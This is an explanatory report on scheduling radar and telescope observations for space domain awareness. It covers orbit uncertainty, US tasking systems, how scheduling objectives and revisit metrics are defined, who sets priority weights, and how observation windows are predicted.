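# AI-assisted sensor tasking for space domain awareness: scheduling, replanning and human oversight

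## What is tracked, with which sensors, and how the work is scheduled today

Space domain awareness (the older term is space situational awareness) means detecting, tracking, identifying and understanding objects and events in Earth orbit. Satellite operators rely on it to avoid collisions, and armed forces to know what other countries' satellites are doing. It depends on observations from radars and telescopes, and these observations are scarce. Tens of thousands of objects are in orbit, while the United States can call on several hundred sensors, many of which can follow only one or a few objects at a time.

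A person or a program has to decide which objects a sensor should observe, which is called tasking, and set the order and times of those observations, which is called scheduling. A scheduler is software that does either job. "Object" is short for "resident space object", which means anything in orbit that a sensor can track, including working and dead satellites, spent rocket stages and pieces of debris.

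### Orbits and the catalogue

How often a sensor can observe an object depends first on the object's altitude. The European Space Agency's annual *Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026) sets the upper limit of low Earth orbit at 2,000 km. An object at 500 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and crosses the sky above any one site in roughly ten minutes or less. ESA's band for geostationary orbit runs from 35,586 to 35,986 km. A satellite there stays over nearly the same longitude, so a telescope on that side of the Earth can observe it repeatedly all night, but one on the opposite side never can. Medium Earth orbit lies in between. The best-known satellites there are navigation satellites, which orbit at about 18,100 to 24,300 km and take roughly half a day per revolution. Some objects follow elongated orbits that cross between regimes.

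The catalogue is the maintained list of known objects, with an estimated orbit for each. ESA counts an object as catalogued only if a surveillance system keeps its orbit up to date over a prolonged period. Sensors also detect objects that never meet this standard, for example because they move too unpredictably for anyone to link one observation to the next.

Published counts of tracked objects differ widely. ESA's (2026) online tally, updated on 2 November 2026, lists about 47,360 catalogued objects and about 15,800 working satellites. The US catalogue held 32,687 objects in orbit in December 2025, according to UK Space Agency figures on the newswire WiredGov. Part of the difference probably comes from sources, since ESA's annual report combines US data with other catalogues, including the Russian catalogue Vimpel. The US military also tracks objects that it has not formally added to its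 public catalogue, which may be why its own rounded count (more than 47,000 in April 2024) is close to ESA's. Comparing two networks by catalogue size therefore requires checking what each one counts.

No catalogue is complete. Using a statistical model, ESA estimates that about 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm are in orbit, some 20,000 of them unlisted. There are also 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. These are commonly called "lethal non-trackable" debris, according to the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, because they are big enough to wreck a satellite but too small to track accurately, however the sensors are scheduled.

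### Why an orbit estimate goes stale

No sensor measures an orbit directly. Software fits an orbit to a series of observations, and the result is six numbers for a stated moment, three for position and three for velocity. Write $x$ for the true values and $\hat{x}$ for the estimate. The covariance is then

$$P = E\left[(x-\hat{x})(x-\hat{x})^{T}\right]$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. This is a six-by-six matrix. The entries on its diagonal give the variance of each number, and the other entries give the degree to which the errors move together. For position alone, one can picture an ellipsoid around the predicted point, inside which the object probably lies. It is usually long and thin, and it points along the direction of travel.

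Errors in the estimated size of the orbit cause both that shape and most of the staleness. Objects in larger orbits take longer to go round, so an error in size becomes a timing error that accumulates. If the orbit's size (its semi-major axis) is wrong by a small amount $\delta a$ and the rest of the estimate is perfect, an object on a near-circular orbit drifts $3\pi\,\delta a$ from its predicted position with every revolution. An error of 10 metres therefore puts the object about 94 metres further off each revolution. At fifteen revolutions a day, typical of low orbit, that comes to about 1.4 km after one day and 10 km after a week.

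And this assumes that the software models the forces perfectly. It does not. In low orbit the thin upper atmosphere drags on every object, and its density changes with solar activity in ways that forecasters predict poorly. Higher up, the pressure of sunlight does similar work on a smaller scale. Orbit software accounts for both effects when it carries the covariance forward in time:

$$P(t_1) = \Phi\,P(t_0)\,\Phi^{T} + Q$$

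Here $\Phi$ maps small errors now to errors later, and $Q$ adds uncertainty to account for errors in the force model. A new observation shrinks $P$ again. The expected information gain of an observation is the predicted size of that reduction, and many schedulers are designed to maximise it.

Manoeuvres are a worse problem, because the covariance normally makes no allowance for them. A satellite that changes its speed by a tenth of a metre per second along its track will be about 26 km from its predicted place a day later, while the catalogue still shows a small ellipsoid around the wrong point. For a telescope observing geostationary orbit, 26 km is about 0.04 degrees, so the satellite is probably still in the image. For a radar tracking a low satellite 1,000 km away, it can be as much as 1.5 degrees, enough for a narrow beam to miss. A small covariance therefore does not guarantee what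 operators call custody, which means knowing an object's orbit well enough to find it again when needed.

### Radars and telescopes

A radar supplies its own illumination. It works by day, by night and through cloud, and it measures an object's direction, distance and usually the rate at which the distance changes. Its range is limited because the signal spreads out on the way up and the echo spreads out on the way back. The returned power therefore falls with the fourth power of distance, so the echo from an object at 36,000 km is about 1.7 million times weaker than the echo from the same object at 1,000 km.

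A telescope collects reflected sunlight, which reaches both objects at full strength, so the signal weakens with distance only on the return leg, and the loss over the same distances is a factor of about 1,300. Radars therefore do most of the tracking in low orbit, and telescopes do most of it near geostationary orbit. A telescope on the ground usually needs a dark, clear sky and a sunlit object. Telescopes in orbit avoid the weather. Telescopes measure only angles, so analysts have to infer the distance from several observations spread over time. A few networks also use passive radio receivers, which can locate a satellite only while it transmits.

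For scheduling, it matters just as much whether a sensor searches or points. Searching can find new objects, while pointing updates the data on known ones. The Space Fence, a US radar on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, searches by transmitting a wide, fan-shaped beam and recording whatever crosses it, so nobody has to request a particular object. A dish antenna or a telescope with a narrow field of view has to point at an object's expected position. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, can do both, but pulses used to follow one object are unavailable for searching. Tasking mostly concerns the sensors that point and how the phased arrays divide their time.

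The most quoted figures for the size of the American effort come from a talk by Maj. Gen. Gregory Gagnon, then the Space Force's head of intelligence, at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, on 2 May 2024. He said there were about 1,000 priority targets, out of some 9,500 satellites, and 600 sensors around the world to watch them (Breaking Defense, 2024). The targets include some American satellites that might come under threat, and the sensors include those of allies and commercial companies. In December 2019, he said, the government had two to three dozen sensors, most of them designed to track missiles. Warnings of satellite manoeuvres had meanwhile risen from six or seven a month to about 11,000. These figures are now two and a half years old, and the number of working satellites has since grown by more than half, so the ratio of targets to sensors may have changed.

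### A day in the Space Surveillance Network

The core of the American system is the Space Surveillance Network, the military's worldwide set of ground and space sensors. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, commands the network and keeps the catalogue. The squadron had about 115 permanent staff in April 2024, according to the U.S. Space Force's *18th Space Defense Squadron*. A sister squadron at Dahlgren, Virginia, is its backup.

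*SNARE (Sensor Network Autonomous Resilient Extensible)* (2021) gives a detailed public account of how the network schedules its sensors. Carden, Burchett and Reed wrote it at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They were proposing a replacement of their own design, so they had reason to dwell on the old system's faults, but their description of the routine is specific. At that time the network had more than 30 ground-based radars and telescopes, plus telescopes in orbit, for a catalogue of more than 20,000 objects.

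The central program is the Special Perturbations (SP) Tasker, which came into use in late 2005. Special perturbations is an accurate, computer-intensive way of predicting an orbit by adding up the forces on the object step by step. The SP Tasker's predecessor was "greedy", favouring high-priority objects so strongly that low-priority ones often got no observations.

The cycle begins with incoming tracks, each a series of measurements of one object by one sensor. Software compares each track with the catalogue and, if it matches a known object, uses it to update that object's orbit. A track that matches nothing, called an uncorrelated track, often becomes a new entry, which needs further observations before anyone can rely on it.

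The SP Tasker runs once a day. Its inputs are the state of the catalogue, each object's priority category and data requirement, and each sensor's recent performance, including which objects it observed and roughly how many tracks it delivers per day. From these it computes a Consolidated Task List for the next day, designed to yield the most information the network's limited capacity allows.

Each sensor then receives a list of objects, with the number of tracks and observations expected for each but no times. Each site makes its own timetable, using its own local process. Carden and colleagues defend this arrangement because the sites have minute-by-minute information that the central program lacks, such as how long a given dish takes to swing from one part of the sky to another and whether there are clouds over a given telescope. But without times in the list, two sites may observe the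 same object within minutes of each other, and headquarters cannot tell from the list when any object will next be observed.

The SP Tasker runs once a day. If a sensor breaks down, a satellite manoeuvres or a rocket launches unexpectedly between runs, people adjust the tasking by hand.

Carden and colleagues simulated 1,000 objects manoeuvring at once and compared the SP Tasker, which plans once a day, with their own scheme, in which each sensor keeps choosing its next target from shared, up-to-date data. Their scheme cut the average recovery time (the time needed to collect three tracks on an object after first spotting it again) by six hours. They built the simulation themselves, and a thousand simultaneous manoeuvres is an extreme test, so the result is decent evidence that a once-a-day plan can lose hours when much changes at once, but weak evidence about an ordinary day.

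### What has changed since 2021

Most public news is about the command system around the SP Tasker. In 2021 that was SPADOC (Space Defense Operations Center), a computer system from the 1980s. The Air Force began one replacement in 2009 and cancelled it in 2018 after spending nearly a billion dollars, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software 'operational'* (2025). Because they could not switch SPADOC off, U.S. Space Force engineers and their contractor kept it running in the meantime by moving its software to modern processors through emulation.

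The current replacement is ATLAS, the Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System, which L3Harris has been building since 2018. It was due in 2022, but the U.S. Space Force (2025) announced its operational acceptance at the end of September 2025, after a trial of nearly a year. Shannon Pallone, the acquisition official responsible for ATLAS, told Breaking Defense that by then operators were already using it as their primary system for producing the catalogue.

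ATLAS's acceptance did not settle whether SPADOC could be retired. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that ATLAS, "as tested, did not contain the minimum viable capability" for retiring the old system. That test took place before acceptance, so later versions may have added the missing capability. A Space Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service planned to retire SPADOC during 2026 (*Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*). In July, L3Harris (2026) wrote that ATLAS, its own product, had replaced SPADOC, but the Space Force does not appear to have announced a shutdown.

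What has become of the SP Tasker matters more for scheduling, but there is little public information about it. Ayre's *ATLAS*, an official article published about six months after the system's acceptance, lists sensor planning and tasking among its functions but does not state how often the system computes a new task list. Retiring SPADOC would not necessarily retire the SP Tasker. Space Operations Command's *Space Defense Squadrons* (2023), a directive on which unit runs what, treats the SP Tasker as a separate program on separate computers, in use at both squadrons. The daily run may well continue in some form, but anyone who depends on the network would need to confirm this.

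### Commercial sensors and the civil system

Most of Gagnon's 600 sensors must lie outside the Space Surveillance Network, and the US military directs some of them quite differently. The Joint Commercial Operations cell (JCO) obtains observations from commercial companies, chiefly to watch for threats to satellites. On 12 June 2025 it updated *JCO Mission Gaps*, a list of its shortcomings for vendors who might help fix them. According to that document, the cell kept a single list of objects for high-rate revisit, meaning frequent repeat observation, ranked by publicly available information and their behaviour in orbit. It sent the list to its providers through the Unified Data Library, the Space Force's shared data store, and the providers worked through it in order of rank.

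Nobody optimised across the companies. If ten telescopes in one region have the same list on a clear night, all ten may observe the top object they can see, while the fortieth gets nothing. Geography spreads the effort out somewhat, since sensors in different places have different objects overhead. Some duplication may be welcome for the few objects at the very top, but it is wasteful further down the list. The cell also lacked accurate predictions of where the gaps would fall. It had no display of which sensors were available, and its staff checked dashboards by hand and relied on the providers to report when data stopped arriving. It could not redirect sensors around the clock, and it was still integrating MACHINA, a government program for sending out tasks and collecting the replies.

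So the two arrangements had nearly opposite faults. The SP Tasker divided the work among sensors, but only once a day. The JCO could change its list whenever it liked, but did not divide the work at all. (A document written to attract vendors will naturally stress what is missing, and the cell may have moved on since.)

The commercial side is growing. The Space Force spent nearly $124 million on commercial space data and services of all kinds between 2023 and 2025 (Albon 2026, *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data*). In October 2026, it chose six commercial space-tracking firms for a new reserve (Albon 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*).

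On the civil side, the US Office of Space Commerce runs the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which helps satellite operators avoid collisions. More than 70 owners and operators had joined by August 2026, but the system was still in pilot mode because its budget was uncertain (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). TraCSS is a coordination service, not a sensor network, so the quality of its warnings depends on observations that other organisations schedule.

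### Three things that go by the name of AI

Vendors and officials use "AI" to describe very different kinds of software, so a buyer who does not ask which kind is on offer risks testing for the wrong faults.

The SP Tasker is optimisation software. People specify a goal and a set of limits, and the program searches for the plan that best serves the goal within those limits. Engineers can read the goal, change it, and check a plan against it. When the program produces a bad plan, the likely causes are a badly chosen goal, out-of-date inputs, or a search that stopped too early. The MITRE scheme also relies on rules that people wrote, although its sensors are autonomous. Each sensor ranks objects by a fixed formula, in which an object's value rises with its importance, its uncertainty and the time since it was last observed.

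A trained policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation to the next observation. Developers train it on a simulated sensor network instead of writing it by hand, adjusting it to earn a higher reward, which is a score for good tracking. Once trained, it can choose observations very quickly, which helps when plans change by the minute. But its choices are hard to explain, and they may be poor under distribution shift, when real conditions differ from those in the simulator. Neither the SP Tasker nor the JCO's ranked list, as described above, is a trained policy.

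A language-model assistant works with text. If an operator typed that two telescopes should look at a certain satellite after its next manoeuvre, the assistant would draft the collect requests, the messages that ask a particular sensor to observe a particular object. It might also summarise why a plan changed overnight. Other software, called by the assistant, would normally calculate the orbits and produce the schedule. The assistant's typical mistake is a plausible message with the wrong object number, which a test of the scheduler would not catch.

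## Stating what the schedule should achieve

Scheduling software of any kind can only rank schedules by comparing numbers, so someone first has to write a formula that scores how good a schedule is. Engineers call this formula the objective function, or just the objective. Mission aims are rarely stated as formulas, and a typical one is "Warn us if anyone approaches our satellites." To turn that aim into a formula, someone has to decide which objects matter and by how much, what counts as knowing an object well enough, and how to combine the results for thousands of objects over many hours.

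Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, write the problem in a general form that fits most methods. The scheduler should minimise

$$E\left[\sum_{k}\Big(J(C_{k+1})+\lambda\,U(a_k)\Big)\right]$$

$C_{k+1}$ is the catalogue after the observations $a_k$, and $J$ combines the uncertainty of all its objects into one score, where lower is better. $U$ is an optional penalty for actions such as swinging a telescope across the sky, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (VISTA itself is a trained policy whose reward expresses the same goal.) $J$ has to include almost everything an operator cares about, because anything left out of both $J$ and $U$ has no effect on the schedule.

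### Categories, suffixes and revisit requirements

The US military gives each object a category from 1 to 5, which indicates its priority, and a letter suffix, which indicates how much data it needs. In 2021, Carden and colleagues described the scheme as current. *Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a partly redacted US Strategic Command directive, describes it more fully, though the details may have changed since.

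In the directive, Category 1 covered new foreign launches, manoeuvres and satellites about to re-enter. Category 2 included "high interest" satellites, domestic launches and any object whose orbit estimate had not been updated for a long time. Routine objects, such as dead satellites, rocket bodies and debris, went into Categories 3 to 5. The category also set the deadline for reporting. A site tracking objects near the Earth had five minutes to send in Category 1 observations, an hour for Category 2 and eight hours for the rest.

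Suffix A meant that a radar should take every observation it could on every pass, up to a limit of 50. Suffix G meant one pass a day, alternating between northbound and southbound passes, with six observations from a dish radar or three from a phased array. The directive set upper limits because collecting surplus data on one object uses sensor time needed for another. It suggested tracking high-interest working satellites every hour or two, and debris perhaps once a day.

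Most suffixes specify how many observations to make but don't limit the gap between them. Two passes a day can be 90 minutes apart, which leaves more than 22 hours without an observation. Suffix U is an exception, since it specifies the greatest possible separation. A revisit requirement sets the longest gap allowed between consecutive observations of the same object.

Joint Commercial Operations' *EO Sensor Provider (LEO)* (2025) sets requirements for how often companies with telescopes must observe objects in low orbit. It ranks objects from 0, the highest priority, to 5. The maximum gap between observations is 15 minutes for rank 1, 45 minutes for rank 2, four hours for rank 3 and 12 hours for rank 4. Rank 5 requires two observations a day, with no maximum gap.

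These limits apply "outside of solar exclusion", so time when the Sun prevents a telescope from observing does not count. A company can therefore meet its contract even if an object goes unobserved for hours. A requirement can also far exceed what the sensors can deliver. In June 2025, Joint Commercial Operations wanted to revisit high-priority objects in low orbit every 30 minutes, but it was collecting only about 5% of what it needed there. The choice of objective cannot close a gap that large and only determines which objects do not get the observations they need.

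### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure is total position uncertainty. Take the position part of each object's covariance, $P_i^{\text{pos}}$, and add up over the catalogue:

$$U_{\text{total}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}P_i^{\text{pos}}}$$

The trace (tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries, so each square root is the typical size of the position error. The total is easy to read because it is in kilometres, but a few nearly lost objects can dominate it. One piece of debris with an uncertainty of 1,000 km counts as much as 10,000 objects with uncertainties of 100 metres each.

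Expected information gain compares the uncertainty before and after an observation as a ratio. Smith and DeMars use the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the errors follow a bell curve and the equations are roughly linear, it comes to

$$g_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det P_i^{-}}{\det P_i^{+}}$$

where $P_i^{-}$ is the covariance without the observation and $P_i^{+}$ the covariance with it. Smith and DeMars evaluate every observation at one common reference time. This makes an observation at noon comparable with one at midnight, since part of the benefit of the earlier one will have worn off by then. *Unified Orbit-Attitude Estimation and Sensor Tasking Framework* (2026) maximises "mutual information", which is normally the same quantity under another name.

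The determinant (det) measures the volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid, so halving any one axis gives the same gain. Suppose an object's ellipsoid is 10 km long and 100 metres wide. Leaving velocity aside, an observation that cuts the width to 50 metres gets the same score as one that cuts the length to 5 km, although the second does far more to help a sensor find the object again.

Simpler scores also have side effects. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026), which covers the region between the Earth and the Moon, scores each observation as $\ln \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, where the information matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much the observation reveals about the orbit. The trace scales with the inverse square of the distance, so without the logarithm a few close approaches would dominate the sum. But the score does not account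 for what the catalogue already contains, and nothing in the sum itself discourages repeating an observation immediately.

Even a gain that allows for existing knowledge can produce surprising behaviour. In the simulations of *Information-Driven Search and Track of Novel Space Objects* (2024), a sensor searching for new objects tended to stay on one it had just found, or return to it, because further measurements would determine its orbit more precisely. The method still beat a simple scanning pattern over 100 trials, but an operator who had asked for a search might see this behaviour and think the sensor was faulty.

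Because the covariance does not account for possible manoeuvres, observing a satellite again after an hour appears to offer little gain, even if operators are watching it because it might move. A revisit requirement would still require the observation, which is a good reason to use both kinds of measure.

Priority-weighted gain multiplies each object's gain by a weight $w_i$ before adding up:

$$G=\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

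The gain $g_i$ can be information gain or simply the reduction in kilometres, and the choice affects what the weights mean.

### Measuring gaps

Total violation time, as Carden and colleagues define it, is the accumulated time during which an object fails to meet its revisit requirement. If the requirement is $R$ and the gaps between observations are $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, then

$$\text{TVT}=\sum_k \max(0,\;d_k-R)$$

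If an object must be observed at least every 30 minutes and is observed at minutes 0, 20, 70 and 90, the gaps are 20, 50 and 20 minutes. Only the 50-minute gap is too long. It exceeds the limit by 20 minutes, which is the violation time, so the object met its requirement for 70 of the 90 minutes, or 78% of the period.

If the reporting period runs to minute 180 and nobody observes the object again, the last gap lasts 90 minutes and should add another 60 minutes of violation. A program that counts only the gaps between two observations will still report 20 minutes, and it will give a perfect score to an object that nobody observed at all. *Measuring Revisit Time*, a help page for orbit-analysis software from the company AGI, sensibly counts the whole period as the gap if there was no coverage.

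The revisit rate interval is less well defined. Carden and colleagues describe it as the rate of "useful" revisits, based on the 95th-percentile gap. Read as a length of time, it is

$$\text{RRI}=\min\{d:\ \text{at least 95\% of the gaps are no longer than } d\}$$

In the example this is 50 minutes, because with only three gaps the longest one is the 95th percentile. (A spreadsheet that interpolates between values will give 47.)

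Joint Commercial Operations also uses the term "revisit rate interval" but reports the percentage of successful "revisit bins". Presumably this means dividing the day into equal intervals and checking whether each contains an observation. With 30-minute bins, the example scores two out of three. Two consecutive bins could both pass with observations almost an hour apart, one at the start of the first bin and the other at the end of the second. Two suppliers can therefore quote a revisit rate interval for the same night and mean different things.

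The percentile also doesn't reflect how long the worst 5% of gaps are. If an object has nineteen gaps of ten minutes and one of ten hours, its 95th-percentile gap is ten minutes, even though the long gap takes up three quarters of the time. AGI's software can also calculate the percentile by time spent in gaps, which would give ten hours. Against a 30-minute requirement, the total violation time would be 570 minutes, so anyone given either the percentile or the total violation time should ask for the other as well.

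### One free slot

A telescope has one free slot and can use it to observe any one of three objects. The last column treats each uncertainty as an error along a single axis, so the information gain is the logarithm of the ratio of "before" to "after".

| Object | Weight | Before | After | Reduction | Weighted reduction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 km | 0.5 km | 2.5 km | 25 | 1.79 |
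| B | 1 | 20 km | 1 km | 19 km | 19 | 3.00 |
| C | 1 | 60 km | 58 km | 2 km | 2 | 0.03 |

Any of these rules would sound reasonable in a requirements document, but each picks a different object. "Most uncertain first" picks C and uses the slot to reduce its uncertainty by 2 km. The rule will pick C again next time, even if the view is still as poor, because 58 km is still the largest uncertainty. "Largest reduction" picks B, and "weighted reduction" picks A.

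Unweighted information gain also selects B here, but it can give a different result from "largest reduction". If the telescope could cut C from 60 km to 40 km, "largest reduction" would select C, because its 20 km reduction would exceed B's 19 km, while information gain would still select B.

A gets the slot under "weighted reduction" only because someone chose a weight of 10. With any weight below 7.6, B would get it. If the software weights information gain instead, A gets the slot with any weight above about 1.7. A weight of 5 would therefore give the slot to B under weighted reduction but to A under weighted information gain, so an engineer who changes the measure without resetting the weights also changes the priorities.

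### The tasker that neglected low priorities

Category 1 outranks Category 3, but the categories have no weights to determine how many Category 3 objects would justify delaying one in Category 1. The easiest rule to program is for the scheduler to always serve the higher category first, no matter how many lower-category objects are delayed.

The "greedy" tasker that the network used until late 2005 seems to have come close to this, since Carden and colleagues report that it often disregarded low-priority objects. Under the 2004 directive, an object's category was supposed to rise as its orbit estimate aged, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the neglect. Such neglect matters even to someone who cares only about high-priority objects. Debris that goes unobserved for long enough has to be searched for, and until it is found, nobody can give a reliable warning if it is about to hit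 an important satellite.

Its replacement, the SP Tasker, may have the opposite fault. *Evolutionary sensor allocation for the Space Surveillance Network* (2018) states that the SP Tasker ignores priority, whereas Carden and colleagues list priority among the things it uses. Both papers promote an alternative. This is a guess, but they could both be right if the program uses an object's category to set how many tracks that object needs and then treats every needed track alike.

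### Averages that hide neglected objects

Most objectives are sums over the catalogue, and a sum can improve while some of its terms get worse. A similar problem arises with weather satellites. For one constellation of three, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, calculated an average gap between observations of 3.9 hours, a 95th-percentile gap of 6.1 hours and a maximum of 7.4 hours, all averaged over the globe. At the worst-served place, the maximum was 11.1 hours. *Alternative Methods of Describing Satellite Revisit Rate*, also about NOAA's satellites, warns that a phrase like "every four hours" can mislead users for this reason.

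The same caution applies to MITRE's results for its own scheme, SNARE. Carden and colleagues found that SNARE cut average violation time by 78 minutes "across 98 percent of the catalog". An operator would want to know which objects make up the other 2%, which would be 400 objects in a catalogue of 20,000.

Some objectives give every object equal weight. *Time Invariant Sensor Tasking for Catalog Maintainance of LEO Space Objects* (Chowdhury, Harsha M and colleagues, 2025) proposes pointing ground sensors to maximise the expected number of objects in view. This needs far less computation than tracking every object's covariance, but an object last observed a minute ago counts as much as one unobserved for a week.

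One remedy is to maximise the result for the worst-served object. *Multi-Spacecraft Predictive Sensor Tasking for Cislunar Space Situational Awareness* (2023) sets out both versions. If $I_j(u)$ is the information that schedule $u$ collects on object $j$, the two objectives are

$$\max_u \sum_j I_j(u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_u \min_j I_j(u)$$

The second cannot sacrifice one object to benefit the others, but a single object with a poor view can take up all the observing effort. It would select C if applied to the uncertainties in the one-slot case.

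A minimum standard for every object is probably more practical. The operator sets a maximum gap or uncertainty that no object may exceed, and the software maximises weighted gain within that limit. If the sensors cannot keep every object within the limit, the software should list each object that exceeds it. Joint Commercial Operations' *Data Curation Data and Analytics* (2025) includes similar reporting as a desirable feature, not a minimum requirement, with revisit intervals and gap times broken down by orbit regime and priority level.

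### Who sets the weights

In 2004 the Space Control Center, which ran the network's daily operations, had final authority over all tasking. A program called AUTOTASKER sorted routine objects into Categories 3, 4 and 5. Staff at the centre could change a site's tasking on any object by voice at any time, and the change lasted until the next daily message or until they cancelled it. Outside agencies needed advance approval, and sites had to report any tasking that reached them through unauthorised channels. Sites settled conflicts within the routine categories on their own, but had to call the centre about most conflicts between two Category 1 objects.

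A weighted sum fixes all the trade-offs in advance, including the hardest ones, which people previously made one at a time. The person who set the weights may never have considered the two objects now competing, so leaving the weights unreviewed is risky. A satellite given a weight of 10 during a crisis will keep getting slots for years unless someone lowers the weight.

At Joint Commercial Operations, the command centres may change the priority list, and low-orbit telescope companies then have ten minutes during working hours to adjust. But in June 2025 the cell still needed rules for when to add a newly discovered, possibly threatening object to the list and when to remove it. If objects are added more readily than they are removed, a high rank gradually loses its meaning.

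Software can also change priorities. In SNARE, for example, detecting a manoeuvre automatically tightens the requirements for that object. Whoever approves the weights should approve the rules for these automatic changes too.

Users also disagree about what the schedule should achieve. A team that issues collision warnings wants reasonable accuracy on tens of thousands of objects, most of them debris, while a team that watches for threats wants a few satellites observed every 15 minutes. If the software simply adds up both teams' scores, the team whose measure produces larger numbers will get most of the observation slots, even if nobody intended that. In *A Normalized Weighted Entropy Measure for Sensor Allocation Within Simulations*, Ahner avoids this in military simulations by putting the requirements on a common scale before applying the commander's priorities, which can differ between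 phases of an operation. The common scale prevents differences in units from skewing the schedule, but someone with authority over both teams still has to choose the weights or give each team a fixed share of sensor time.

### Checks before accepting an objective

An operator can test an objective without reading any code.

- Work a few one-slot cases by hand, using real objects, and compare the software's choice with what an experienced scheduler would do. If they differ, find out which of them is wrong before changing anything.
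- Double and halve each important weight. If the schedule barely changes, the exact value is not worth arguing about. If it changes a lot, a named person should be able to defend the value.
- Ask for the 20 worst-served objects in each category, with the date of each one's last observation.
- Feed in an object that no sensor has observed, and another whose last observation was long ago. Both should show up as violations.
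- Find out when the clock stops. Daylight, cloud and sensor breakdowns may all be fair excuses for a supplier, but the object can manoeuvre during any of them.
- Get the name of the person who may change the weights, the name of whoever takes over at night, and the date on which the current values expire.

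## Predicting when each object can be observed

Whatever its weights, a scheduler can choose only among observation windows, the intervals in which a given sensor can physically observe a given object. Software calculates these windows in advance from geometry and forecasts. The Sun's position next Tuesday follows from geometry and needs no probability, but cloud cover and whether the satellite will have manoeuvred by then have to be forecast. If a program reduces all of this to a yes or no, the scheduler cannot distinguish a doubtful window from a certain one.

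### The geometry, step by step

*Introduction to the Sky Survey Schedule (SSS) framework* (Yuan and Lin, 2025) describes a scheduler for telescope networks from China's Purple Mountain Observatory. Any telescope scheduler has to make much the same calculations, but a radar needs only the first two.

1. Carry the orbit forward to each moment of interest and subtract the position of the site. This gives the line of sight $p$ from the sensor to the object.
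2. Test elevation and range. The elevation $\epsilon$ is the object's angle above the horizon, and $\sin\epsilon = p\cdot u/\lVert p\rVert$, where $u$ is a unit vector pointing straight up. Yuan and Lin required at least 12° in their trial. Range matters most to radars. An object at 500 km altitude is about 1,700 km away at 10° elevation, and its echo is then more than 100 times weaker than when it is overhead.
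3. Check that the site is dark. Yuan and Lin use nautical twilight as the limit, which means the Sun must be at least 12° below the horizon.
4. Check that the object is in sunlight. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the object and the Sun at the Earth's centre, $r$ the object's distance from that centre and $R$ the Earth's radius. The object is lit if $\varphi<90^\circ$ or $r\sin\varphi>R$.
5. Measure the object's angle from the Sun and the Moon, which brighten the sky around them.
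6. Discard objects that are too faint for the telescope or cross its field of view too briefly.

Steps 3 and 4 leave little time to observe objects in low orbits. A satellite passing directly overhead at 500 km enters the Earth's shadow once the Sun is about 22° below the horizon. Near the equator, that gives a telescope about 40 minutes after dusk and 40 before dawn. A geostationary satellite enters the shadow only in the weeks around each equinox, for at most about 70 minutes a night.

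Brightness is only partly geometry. Astronomers measure it in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object:

$$m = m_0 + 5\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{d}{1000\ \text{km}}\right) + \Delta(\alpha)$$

Here $d$ is the distance, and $\Delta(\alpha)$ is the loss of brightness when the telescope sees part of the unlit side. Doubling the distance makes the object 1.5 magnitudes fainter. The uncertain term is $m_0$, the object's brightness at 1,000 km when fully lit, because it changes as the satellite turns and a flat panel can flash brightly.

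Yuan and Lin turn some of these conditions into weights. They give a patch of sky too close to the Moon a weight of 0, the zone around it 0.3, and everything farther away 1, and they describe these values as preliminary. At low elevation, they multiply the weight by 0.6. Such weights are a reasonable way to rank views, but a weight of 0.3 does not mean an observation has a 30% chance of success.

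Slew time, the time a telescope needs to swing to its next target and settle, also depends on geometry, including where the telescope was pointing before. The prediction software cannot subtract it from an observation window until the order of observations is set, so the scheduler has to account for it.

### How orbit error closes a window

All of these steps assume that the catalogue has the orbit right. If it does not, the telescope may point at an empty patch of sky during a window that looks perfectly good. Harris, Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*, measure how long an orbit estimate stays usable by its "shelf life". This is the time until the predicted direction is more than half a degree from the true one:

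$$t^{*}=\min\{t:\ \theta(t)>0.5^\circ\}$$

The angle $\theta$ is measured at the sensor. Half a degree is the distance from the centre to the edge of a one-degree field of view, which they treat as typical.

If the catalogue has a low satellite's semi-major axis wrong by 100 metres, the satellite drifts $3\pi\times 100$ m, about 0.94 km, from its predicted position with every revolution. Viewed side-on from 1,000 km away, half a degree spans 8.7 km, so the satellite leaves the field of view after about nine revolutions, or 15 hours. If it passes directly overhead at 500 km, half a degree spans only 4.4 km, and the satellite leaves the field after about seven hours. For a geostationary satellite 40,000 km away, half a degree spans about 350 km. The same semi-major axis error would take a year to produce that much drift, and the satellite would normally have manoeuvred many times by then.

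Because the error lies along the track, the satellite arrives early or late but stays close to its predicted path. An error of 8.7 km makes it just over a second late. A telescope that points ahead and waits can often recover it, though the wait takes time that could be spent observing another object.

Harris and colleagues calculate a "local" shelf life, as viewed from the sensor that made the observations, and a "global" one, as viewed from directly beneath the object. Their rule of thumb is that a stable orbit estimate should have a global shelf life of at least 24 hours. For a satellite at 500 km, this requires the estimated semi-major axis to be correct to about 30 metres, even if the drag model is perfect.

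Predictions for new objects have a much shorter shelf life. In ten simulated runs, software estimated the orbit of a newly launched object from noisy telescope observations. The local shelf life ranged from 10 minutes to more than ten hours, but the global shelf life was zero in nine of the ten runs. Because telescopes measure only angles, an estimated orbit can look right from one site but be badly wrong from anywhere else. The first follow-up of a new object should therefore go to the sensor that found it, if that sensor can still see it.

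### Measured errors for catalogued objects

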